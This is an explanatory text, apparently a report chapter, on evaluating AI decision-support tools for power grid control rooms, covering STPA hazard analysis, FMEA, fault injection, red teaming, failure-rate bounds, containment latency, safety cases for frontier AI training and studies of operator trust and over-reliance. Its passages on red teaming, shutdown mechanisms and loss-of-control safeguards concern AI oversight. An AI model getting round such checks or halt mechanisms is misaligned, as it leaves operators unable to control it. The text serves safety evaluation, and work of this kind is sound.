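The shutdown and alert mechanisms also need testing under perturbation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) proposes a safety check at runtime, instead of relying on the agent to have learned safe behaviour. The check might let a harmful action through if it uses the same corrupted readings as the agent, and a test that corrupts only the agent's inputs would miss this failure.

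Developers who follow AESIA's advice to repeat the process until the system reaches its goal risk fitting the system to the test. Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions of their controller on 208 validation scenarios to decide what to keep. The submitted version scored 72.93 on those scenarios and 64.39 on 208 new ones, even though it completed slightly more of the new ones (189 against 184). The team hasn't found the cause, but fitting to the first set and a difference between the two sets could both have contributed. Evaluators can notice such a gap only if they keep some scenarios back until the end.

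AESIA also tells providers to keep their test and production environments identical, and the same competition gives a small example of why. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran their software on their own computers, it recalculated at each step how a change in one part of the network affects flows elsewhere. On the competition's platform, it kept using the values for the network's original layout because the platform never updated the object that the software read them from. The controller that achieved 706 completions out of 764 was therefore slightly different from the one the organisers scored.

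## How is the safety of the whole system evaluated?

To evaluate safety, evaluators first identify the harms that people want to prevent, then design tests for them. For the grid company, one such harm is the death of a repair worker because the assistant advised energising the line being repaired. An accuracy score would count that advice as one mistake among many, and if the recorded situations include no repair work, even a score of 100% would not measure this danger.

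Harm can also arise when every part works as specified, as in the example of assistant B. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how the Mars Polar Lander crashed this way. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The leg sensors normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention this. The software therefore registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

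Thomas (2024) presents the crash as a control loop. A controller, in this case the software, acts on a process according to its process model, its internal picture of the process's current state. Feedback keeps the process model up to date. The lander's software received false feedback, so its process model was wrong, and it issued a command that would have been correct on the ground but destroyed the spacecraft.

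### From losses to tests

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such accidents before they happen. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps. The grid company could apply them to an assistant that recommends switching actions (opening and closing circuit breakers). The details here are invented.

The analysts first ask stakeholders which losses they can't accept, in this case death or injury, damaged equipment, and customers without power. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Two examples are a line that is live while a crew is working on it (H1) and a line that carries more current than it can safely bear (H2). A storm isn't a hazard in this sense because the company can't control it. Sensor failure isn't one either, because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who start with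 causes easily overlook others. The analysts then restate each hazard as a safety constraint, such as "no line may be live while a crew is working on it".

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. The assistant sends recommendations to an operator, who opens and closes the breakers. Both receive breaker positions and line loads, and a permit register records where crews are working. The assistant only advises, so it might not count as a controller. Leveson and Thomas write that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results, because the last step tends to uncover the same problems.

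In the third step, the analysts ask when each action would be unsafe. An action can be missing, or taken when it should not be. It can come too early, too late or in the wrong order, and it can last too long or stop too soon. Whether it is unsafe depends on the context. Closing the breaker on line 7, for example, is harmless on most days but not all. In the fourth step, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen, and they base the tests on the answers.

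| Unsafe recommendation | Hazard | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: no advice to relieve line 4 while it is overloaded | H2 | A frozen sensor shows a normal load | Freeze the sensor while the load rises |
| Wrong: advice to close the breaker on line 7 while a crew is working on the line | H1 | The assistant receives permit data 15 minutes late | Issue a permit just after an update, then create a need for line 7 |
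| Late: advice to relieve line 4 arrives after the line has overheated | H2 | Hundreds of storm alarms slow the calculation | Replay a storm at full speed |
| Lasts too long: advice to run line 4 above its normal rating stays on screen after the permitted 20 minutes | H2 | The advice has no expiry time | Let the 20 minutes end during a shift change |

The analysts also have to consider what can go wrong after the AI system gives good advice. An operator might ignore a correct recommendation after a morning of false alarms, or a breaker might stick.

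The pass mark for each test comes from the safety constraint. In the line 7 test, the breaker has to stay open while the crew is at work. The whole system could pass even if the assistant gave deadly advice, because the operator or an automatic interlock could keep the breaker open. STPA is a worst-case method, though, so analysts can't delete an unsafe action from the table just because a safeguard exists. The company should record both whether the system passed and whether the assistant's advice was safe, and treat bad advice as a defect even when the interlock works.

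Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to machine-learning software, describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), the steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpretation when the controller is a trained neural network. The fourth step becomes harder because an analyst can't search the network for the line of code behind a bad command, as they could with a conventional program.

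The analysis can also become outdated. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. One of its constraints requires safeguards to always match the capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. If they no longer do, the organisation has to detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The grid company therefore has to repeat the analysis whenever the vendor replaces the model inside the assistant.

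### Failure mode analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from parts to harms. Engineers list how each component can fail and what would happen as a result. In a common version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability, where a high detectability score means the failure is hard to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

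Suppose the assistant's copy of the permit register can stop updating. The team scores this failure 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detectability, and multiplies the scores to get a priority number of 54. The assistant's screen also freezes sometimes and has to be reloaded, and this failure scores 3 × 6 × 3, which is also 54. The two failures have the same priority, even though the first could kill someone and the second delays an operator by a minute. If the team decided that the frozen screen was slightly harder to detect and raised that score from 3 to 4, its priority number would rise to 72 and the team would fix the screen before the register.

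Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are only rankings. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. A simple remedy is to sort failures by severity first and require action on any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores.

The scores also depend on who gives them. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and found that they relied mainly on assessors' subjective judgement. The paper's own tool has 245 questions, most of them yes-or-no, and the paper warns that such questions can encourage a "checkbox mentality" unless assessors demand evidence for each answer. An FMEA team could likewise require evidence for its scores, using maintenance records for occurrence and tests for detectability.

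Better scores wouldn't help with accidents in which every component works. If the permit register sends its data every 15 minutes, as specified, an engineer looking for broken parts will find nothing wrong with it. Leveson and Thomas also distrust failure probabilities calculated this way. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had predicted that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. FMEA remains useful for sensors, cables and servers, which fail in ways engineers know well.

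### Fault injection, red teaming and handover drills

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault and check whether the alarms, the fallback and the staff respond as planned. The perturbation agents in the 14-bus grid study tested only the software this way. Testers can repeat a fault exactly, so they can compare two versions of a system or check that a repair worked. But the method covers only faults that somebody thought of, and it doesn't show how often they will occur in service.

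Red teaming can find failures that are missing from the hazard table. One successful attempt proves that a failure is possible, but a red team that finds nothing proves much less, since it may have been weak. A red team's success rate also isn't an estimate of the failure rate in service, because the team chooses attempts that are meant to make the system fail.

Current red teaming also misses much of what matters in infrastructure, according to *SoK*, a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure from Australia's research agency CSIRO (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026). Red teams focus too little on failures that spread between connected systems, and on AI tools that act faster than people can approve their actions. Thapa and colleagues want test environments with old equipment, components that only the vendor can inspect, the operators' real procedures and little time to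 intervene. Evaluators would measure whether the attack succeeded, and also whether operators could act on the warnings, whether the fallback started safely and whether the failure spread.

A handover drill tests whether people can take back control. Testers withdraw the assistant in the middle of a task, then record how long operators take to notice and to correctly understand the state of the network, and whether their first actions are safe. An announced drill on a quiet morning will make a control room look better prepared than it is. Drills need repeating because operators can lose the skill over time. Thapa and colleagues argue that organisations have to design human control deliberately and keep exercising it.

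### How much does a clean test record prove?

Suppose testers run n trials and see no dangerous failure. If p is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. With 300 clean trials, the upper bound is about 1%. With 30,000, it is about 0.01%, or one failure in 10,000 trials. For a control room that receives 50 recommendations a day, these upper bounds correspond to one dangerous recommendation every two days and one every 200 days. The true rate may be far lower, since the bound is only the highest rate that is plausible given the trial results. A single failure would raise the bound for 300 trials to about 1.6%.

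This kind of testing cannot practically confirm very low failure rates. To support the battery manufacturer's prediction with 95% confidence, engineers would need 30 million flight hours without a venting, which is more than 3,400 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

The calculation also depends heavily on the trials being independent. Testers often reach a number like 30,000 by taking 300 basic scenarios and running 100 variations of each, with slightly different loads or times of day. If all the variations of a scenario pass or fail together, the testers have effectively run 300 trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. If the results are only partly correlated, a rough correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so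 the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 2,750 independent trials, and the bound is about 0.11%.

Testers can't calculate ρ from trials with no failures, because there is nothing to correlate. They have to estimate it from earlier versions that did fail, or assume a cautious value. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use, because even a million trials without a failure in calm weather wouldn't support a claim about safety in storms.

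Failures can also be linked once the system is in use. Suppose the assistant and a separate checking program each miss one dangerous switching action in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same action only once in 10,000. If both use the same outdated permit register, they could still miss one in 100 together. Thapa and colleagues raise the same concern about companies that share a model, a data service or an update channel.

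### From the start of a failure to its containment

Since testing can't rule out rare failures, evaluators also need to know how quickly an organisation can contain one. Thapa and colleagues include this among five criteria they propose for AI in critical infrastructure. They call it detection-to-containment latency, although they measure it from when the unsafe behaviour starts, before anyone has detected it. The measurement ends when staff have contained the problem, switched to a safe fallback or handed control to someone who can manage it.

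In a hypothetical drill, an overloaded line can last ten minutes before it suffers damage. The alarm takes one minute to appear, the operator needs three to understand it, a supervisor takes four to approve the response, the switching takes two, and staff need one more to confirm that the load has fallen. The total is eleven minutes, one minute too long, even though no step looks especially slow. Letting the operator act without approval would save four minutes, while a perfect detector would save at most one.

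Measured latency depends heavily on when the clock starts. If an assistant uses outdated data for six hours before staff notice, and they correct the problem five minutes later, the latency is five minutes from detection but over six hours from onset. Some published figures cover an even shorter interval. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a system that can stop the output of models in research jobs within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure excludes the time someone needs to notice a problem and decide to give the order.

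The other four criteria cover explanations, resistance to attack, the supply chain and incident response. Thapa and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps an operator decide under time pressure whether to accept the advice, overrule it or fall back on another method. A system should withstand attacks, faults and operational stress when they occur together. For the supply chain, the operator needs an inventory of models and data sources, and must be able to return quickly to an earlier version. A digital signature can show where a component came from, but not that it behaves safely. Incident response has to cover the AI's data, permissions and model as well as the computers it runs on, while people keep the service going by other means.

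Thapa and colleagues illustrate the need for these criteria with a grid assistant that draws on a corrupted source and recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator who is tired of alarms and short of time may accept the recommendation because it appears to follow procedure.

Thapa and colleagues drew the criteria from a review of 226 sources, and they acknowledge that there is little public evidence on failures that spread from one system to another. They present the criteria as analytical requirements and do not set thresholds. Evaluators can often take a threshold from the physical process, such as the ten minutes that the overloaded line can last.

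### Safety cases

A safety case combines all this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 evidence that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this form.

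For the grid company, the claim at the top of the tree might be that the assistant is acceptably safe for recommending switching actions on this network with two trained operators on shift. Below it would be a claim for each hazard, such as "no line is live while a crew is working on it", then the reasons for believing each claim, and then the evidence from interlock tests and drills. The reasons matter as much as the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for AI because it has no argument linking the test evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a certain kind.

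A safety case doesn't have to show that there is no risk. The usual rule in the UK is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that a developer reduces it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Someone with responsibility then has to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues note that this becomes awkward for AI that might cause an existential catastrophe, because even a negligible probability multiplied by an apparently infinite harm is infinite. They think the rule eases the problem, but it is hard to see how, since no cost is disproportionate to preventing infinite harm.

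AI developers have taken up safety cases quickly. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published sketches and templates. In 2025, safety cases featured in the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a set of international research priorities.

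Critics worry about "paper safety", in which a document only confirms a decision that managers have already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development until the system's retirement. But they agree that most AI safety cases fall short, because these rely on tests at the time of deployment that found no problem. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests.

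The comparison with aircraft is partly fair. Aircraft engineers specify how each part should behave and can check whether it does, but training gives a model behaviour that nobody specified. Records of careful development are therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a wing, and the safety argument has to rely more on tests.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, which partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases consider only deployment. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

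A Chinese press account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety of a training run. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. OpenAI was still implementing these guidelines when it published them.

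The written dissent is a sensible defence against paper safety, because it gives someone the job of finding what the training team missed. However, the reviewers who can veto a training run are heads of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, who all work for the company doing the training. The guidelines also give auditors and internal oversight bodies access to check the argument, but not a veto.

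## How are user experience, workload and trust measured?

A safety case for the grid company's assistant might include the claim that it is acceptably safe with two trained operators on shift. Whether this is true depends on how easily the operators can use the assistant, how much attention they have left to question its advice, and how often they notice when the advice is wrong. Questionnaires can help measure the first two, but measuring the third requires a test in which some of the advice is wrong.

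### Usability and workload

The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a ten-statement questionnaire that John Brooke developed at Digital Equipment Corporation in 1986. After using a system, people rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable. Evaluators subtract 1 from each odd-numbered rating and subtract each even-numbered rating from 5, so every statement earns 0 to 4 points. They multiply the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. The ratings below are from an invented operator.

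| Statement (shortened) | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it frequently | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is unnecessarily complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical support | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions are well integrated | 3 | 2 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
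| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 3 | 2 |

The points add up to 30, so the score is 30 × 2.5 = 75. The score is most useful for comparing one version of the display with another. Brooke's original paper reported no test of reliability or validity, according to HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), though other researchers have tested the scale since. None of the ten statements is about whether the system's advice is good, so assistant B, with its fluent paragraphs, could easily outscore assistant A.

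The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Suppose that after a storm drill an operator's ratings, out of 100, are 70, 10, 80, 30, 60 and 50, in that order. The simple average is 50. In the weighted version, the operator also looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picks it. With weights of 4, 0, 5, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 940 ÷ 15, or about 63. A protocol therefore has to specify which version to use. It also has to specify the direction of the performance scale, because a high rating means failure on the original form but success on some adaptations.

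A low workload score can be a bad sign, because an operator who has stopped checking the assistant's advice will probably report less effort than one who still checks it.

### Task success and situation awareness

To measure task success, evaluators divide a realistic job into sub-tasks, write down the correct action for each, and record whether each user completes each sub-task alone, with help or not at all. This shows whether users can operate the tool, but they may still understand the network poorly.

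Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s, testers pause a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. In a power grid test, they might ask which line is carrying the most power, which single failure would overload it, and whether it will still be within its limit in half an hour. They check the answers against the simulator's records. An operator who correctly answers all four questions about current readings but only one of four about the next half hour can read the display but can't predict how the network will change.

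Pausing the task to ask questions interrupts the work and partly tests memory. Testers can instead leave the screens on, ask questions while the operator works, and time the answers. This is closer to normal work, although a question about line 4 may draw the operator's attention to it. With either method, the useful comparison is between the same operators with and without the assistant, because people who rely on its summaries may stop looking at the network themselves.

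### Trust and reliance

Many trust questionnaires for control rooms adapt one by Madsen and Gregor, which divides trust into five constructs. Three cover whether the user judges the system to be reliable, technically competent and understandable. The other two are more emotional: faith that the system will cope with untested situations, and personal attachment to it. Users rate statements such as "The system analyzes problems consistently", and evaluators average the ratings for each construct. Even the reliability rating is only an opinion, so evaluators have to compare it with the system's actual record.

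Hupont, De Moor and colleagues suggest a "trust calibration index" that measures how well users' confidence matches the system's reliability. A simple version would compare how often operators think the assistant is right with how often it actually is. If they estimate 95% during a sensor fault and the true figure is 80%, they overestimate the assistant's reliability by 15 percentage points.

How much people say they trust a system may not match how much they rely on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance through behaviour. They point out that someone may trust a system because it agrees with them, or distrust it but have to rely on it anyway.

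The basic behavioural measure is a two-by-two table of whether the AI was right and whether the person followed its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The table shows the results per 1,000 decisions for the group that saw only the AI's overall verdict.

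| | Advice followed | Advice rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 508 | 242 | 750 |
| AI wrong | 141 | 109 | 250 |

The group followed 68% of the correct advice and rejected 44% of the wrong advice. The 141 cases of following wrong advice are over-reliance, and the 242 cases of rejecting correct advice are under-reliance. There were only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice meant choosing the correct one, and the group made 508 + 109 = 617 correct decisions. Following the AI every time would have produced 750.

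Another group also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one based on its specifications, each with an explanation. Per 1,000 decisions, this group followed 580 correct verdicts and rejected 89 wrong ones. It made more correct decisions overall, 669, but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

Which result is better depends on how much damage each kind of error does. The second group rejected 72 fewer correct verdicts but followed 20 more wrong ones. The display with less information is better if following a wrong verdict does more than 3.6 times (72 ÷ 20) as much damage as rejecting a correct one. The ratio would be far above 3.6 for verdicts that could make a line live while a crew is working on it.

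Hupont and colleagues also suggest measuring the "intervention success rate", the share of interventions that improve the outcome. The rate was 31% in the first group (109 of 351 rejections) and 34% in the second (89 of 259). The second group scored slightly better even though it caught fewer mistakes, so a protocol that uses this indicator should also report the share of wrong advice that people rejected.

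The two-by-two table doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind, because some people who followed its advice would have made the same choice anyway. Testers can check this by asking for an answer before and after the advice, as Raees and Papangelis found in 20 of their 22 studies. They can then calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share who keep their answer when they were already right and the AI was wrong.

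*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates with 46 physicians and CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they saw CORA's answers. They switched in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where they were right and CORA was wrong.

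Both rates differed greatly depending on whether physicians thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer. Relative AI reliance was 77% when they did and 34% when they didn't, while relative self-reliance was 35% and 92%, respectively. The self-reliance figures are imprecise because they come from 23 and 25 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources, although the instructions told them to judge the two separately.

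Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice also changes the task. An operator in a control room usually sees the advice straight away, and committing to an answer first may make people more willing to defend it. The before-and-after method could therefore underestimate how much people over-rely on advice in normal work.

### Automation bias and explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them. The two-by-two table can't record errors of omission because they involve no advice to follow or reject. Testers need separate scenarios for these, such as one where a line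 is overloaded and the assistant gives no warning.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These figures are poor estimates of what happens in a clinic, because the suggestions were deliberately perfect at first and often wrong afterwards, but they show that a protocol can't assume experienced staff will catch mistakes.

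How common overreliance on AI appears also depends on the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. Wrong AI advice made them abandon a correct judgement 38 times, which was about 7% of all 560 assessments but 57% of the 67 in which they changed their judgement to match the AI. Time pressure left the 7% figure about the same but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Both results are only descriptive because the sample was too small for the planned statistical tests.

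Having an AI explain itself often fails to protect users from its errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became less accurate, by 11.3 percentage points, when they saw predictions from an AI with a systematic bias. Adding explanations in the form of images didn't significantly lessen the effect.

The used-car experiment suggests why. Mishra and colleagues expected people to be more careful when shown that the photograph verdict and the specification verdict disagreed, but showing the disagreement made no difference. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and the share of wrong advice that they rejected fell from 37.5% to 25%. Agreement did not indicate accuracy in this experiment, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right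 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so the same mistake could affect both.

Explanations led people to follow 75% of correct advice, up from 70%, but people still rejected about 38–40% of wrong advice, as they had without explanations. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described the AI's reasoning without giving people new evidence about the car. For a grid assistant, a link to the sensor readings may therefore be more useful than another paragraph of reasons, because an operator can check the readings independently.

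Raees and Papangelis report positive results for some interventions, including second opinions and cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they accept an answer. They report no effect for others, including showing the AI's uncertainty and several kinds of explanation. However, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mostly on tasks that had little in common with running a power grid.

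### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Its GridOptions tool is one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid operator's control room. It recommends several strategies for preventing overloads over the next 24 hours and presents evidence for and against each, but control-room operators make every decision.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested a decision-support tool with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. In the first round, each operator filled in a trust questionnaire and worked through 11 sub-tasks. In the second round, three of them carried out a few broader tasks while the researchers recorded them, then completed the NASA-TLX and the SUS.

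| Indicator | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Design accuracy | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency across users | 99.3 | 3 |
| Task success | 90 ± 6.1 | 8 |
| Workload | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3 |
| Usability | 91.7 ± 0.5 | 3 |
| Trust | 69.2 ± 2.0 | 8 |

The first two indicators, design accuracy and consistency, are new. Design accuracy measures how closely the recorded steps of an interaction match those the designers expected, and consistency measures how much the steps vary between operators. The researchers used the Joint Control Framework, which represents an interaction as a sequence of steps on a timeline. Each step is something the operator perceives, decides or does, and the framework assigns it a level, from physical equipment to the overall situation. The GridOptions interaction had 20 steps. For example, the operator identifies the hours with overloads in step 6, picks the best strategy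 in step 14 and reads the exact switching actions in step 20. The only variation was that operators sometimes skipped the last two steps because they already knew the switching actions.

These indicators can reveal a confusing screen, because people who get lost will take unexpected steps. But an operator who chose a dangerous strategy at step 14 could match the expected sequence exactly, while one who stopped to check the strategy against another source would not. A score of 100 is therefore evidence only that the layout is clear. Viebahn and colleagues also don't explain how they turn a sequence of steps into a number, which other teams would need to know before using the indicators.

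No operator failed any of the 11 sub-tasks. Four completed them all without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often.

The margins in the table, which are meant to be standard deviations, need checking before anyone uses the scores as a benchmark. If a perfect score is 100, four perfect scores and an average of 90 imply a standard deviation of at least 10 for task success, not 6.1. The usability margin is also too small, because individual SUS scores go up in steps of 2.5. It would fit raw totals of 36, 37 and 37, which have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Multiplying those totals by 2.5 to convert them to the 100-point scale gives an average of 91.7 and a standard deviation of about 1.2.

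The workload score was 0.0 with no variation, which means that all three operators gave the best possible rating on every scale. No later version of the tool can score better, so the score can't be used to measure improvement. The operators were also doing an undemanding task, analysing the next day's congestion. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, later asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked, and found that time pressure rises as real time approaches. Workload during an unplanned outage could therefore be very different.

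The choice of the three operators makes the usability and workload scores less representative. The researchers chose two for their excellent results in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't affect the later measures. They added a third with weaker results to see whether weaker performance made a difference. This is a reasonable way to study how competent users interact with a tool, but it can't show how usable the tool is for the whole group. The other five operators could have filled in both questionnaires in a few minutes after the first round.

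All eight operators answered the trust questionnaire, which asked about their familiarity with AI tools and general confidence in them, as well as their willingness to use GridOptions every day. They had little familiarity with AI, were neutral about relying on it, and were positive about its potential. Because the trust score of 69.2 combines these topics, it is weak evidence of whether the operators trust GridOptions in particular.

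The most serious limitation is that no task contained a bad recommendation. The study can't show whether operators would notice one, so it can't support the claim that GridOptions reduces over-reliance by offering several options. Viebahn and colleagues make this claim in their description of the tool, and Koster and colleagues repeat it. The design may well help, since comparing strategies takes more thought than accepting one, but neither study tested this.

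Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that different participants or test situations might produce different results, and that people with less trust might use the tool differently. They mention stress and high workload as conditions to test, and propose testing whether the tool helps operators detect and deal with less ideal solutions. The operators made few missteps, so the study also provides little evidence about how they recover from them.

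A follow-up could give each of the same eight people five bad strategies hidden among good ones, for a total of 40 chances to catch a mistake. Even if they caught all 40, the 95% upper bound on the share of mistakes they miss would be about 7%, and higher if the same operator tends to miss similar mistakes. That result would still be much more informative than a usability score.

### A comparison with and without the tool

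An earlier American study had only one participant but a stronger design in some respects. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested ACAT, an early prototype that recommends how to prepare the grid for the loss of a line or transformer. The participant worked through seven scenarios in a replica control room, doing each one both with ACAT and with only the written procedures. The GridOptions study had no such comparison, so its scores can't show whether operators work better with GridOptions than without it.

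The laboratory recorded how long each solution took and calculated two penalties. The action penalty measures how much the participant changed the grid, and the system penalty measures how far the grid remained outside its limits. After each run, participants filled in the NASA-TLX and a questionnaire about their trust in ACAT or the procedures, whichever they had used. A chest harness recorded heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which falls as mental effort rises. Participants were also interviewed to cover what these measures missed.

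ACAT did poorly overall. The participant took longer with it in four of the seven scenarios and had a higher action penalty in four. The participant trusted ACAT less than the procedures on every construct in five scenarios, with averages of about 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 for ACAT and 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures.

The workload measures sometimes gave conflicting results. Heart-rate variability indicated more mental effort with ACAT in several scenarios, but the NASA-TLX showed little difference on average. In one medium-difficulty scenario, the NASA-TLX indicated more effort with ACAT, while the heart data indicated slightly less. The participant also took about twice as long with ACAT as in the first run without it, and trusted it less than the procedures. Yet the solution with ACAT was better, with an action penalty of 182, compared with 369 and 285 in two runs without it. Measuring only trust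 or speed would not have shown this benefit.

Self-assessment was even less reliable. In another scenario, the participant found a complete solution in a practice simulation but left out a step on the main console, confident that it was unnecessary. Some of the grid stayed outside its limits, but the participant still gave their own performance the highest possible rating, as in every other scenario.

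The interviews produced the most practical findings. ACAT identified locations by number, while operators know substations by name, so the participant had to translate each recommendation. ACAT also too often recommended cutting off customers' power. The participant solved every scenario without cutting anyone off, which suggests that some of the low trust was justified. But the researchers didn't classify each recommendation as right or wrong, so they couldn't measure appropriate reliance.

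The study had only one participant, so its results don't show how operators in general would respond. The participant was also new to the test network and its manual, and remembered the solution to one scenario from an earlier run. The study is more useful as a way to find faults in a prototype with few resources, which is how the researchers present it.

### Evaluating people and AI as a team

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that evaluators should test people and AI together much more often. Most benchmarks compare an AI working alone with a person working alone. They think this encourages developers to build replacements for people and to neglect abilities that matter in a colleague, such as asking questions and expressing uncertainty. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that a more accurate AI can make a human-AI team less effective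 if people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong.

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation. The first uses standalone benchmarks for quick screening. The second uses substitutes for human users so that developers can try many designs. The third uses real participants and is for systems close to deployment or for measuring how well teams perform in a new field.

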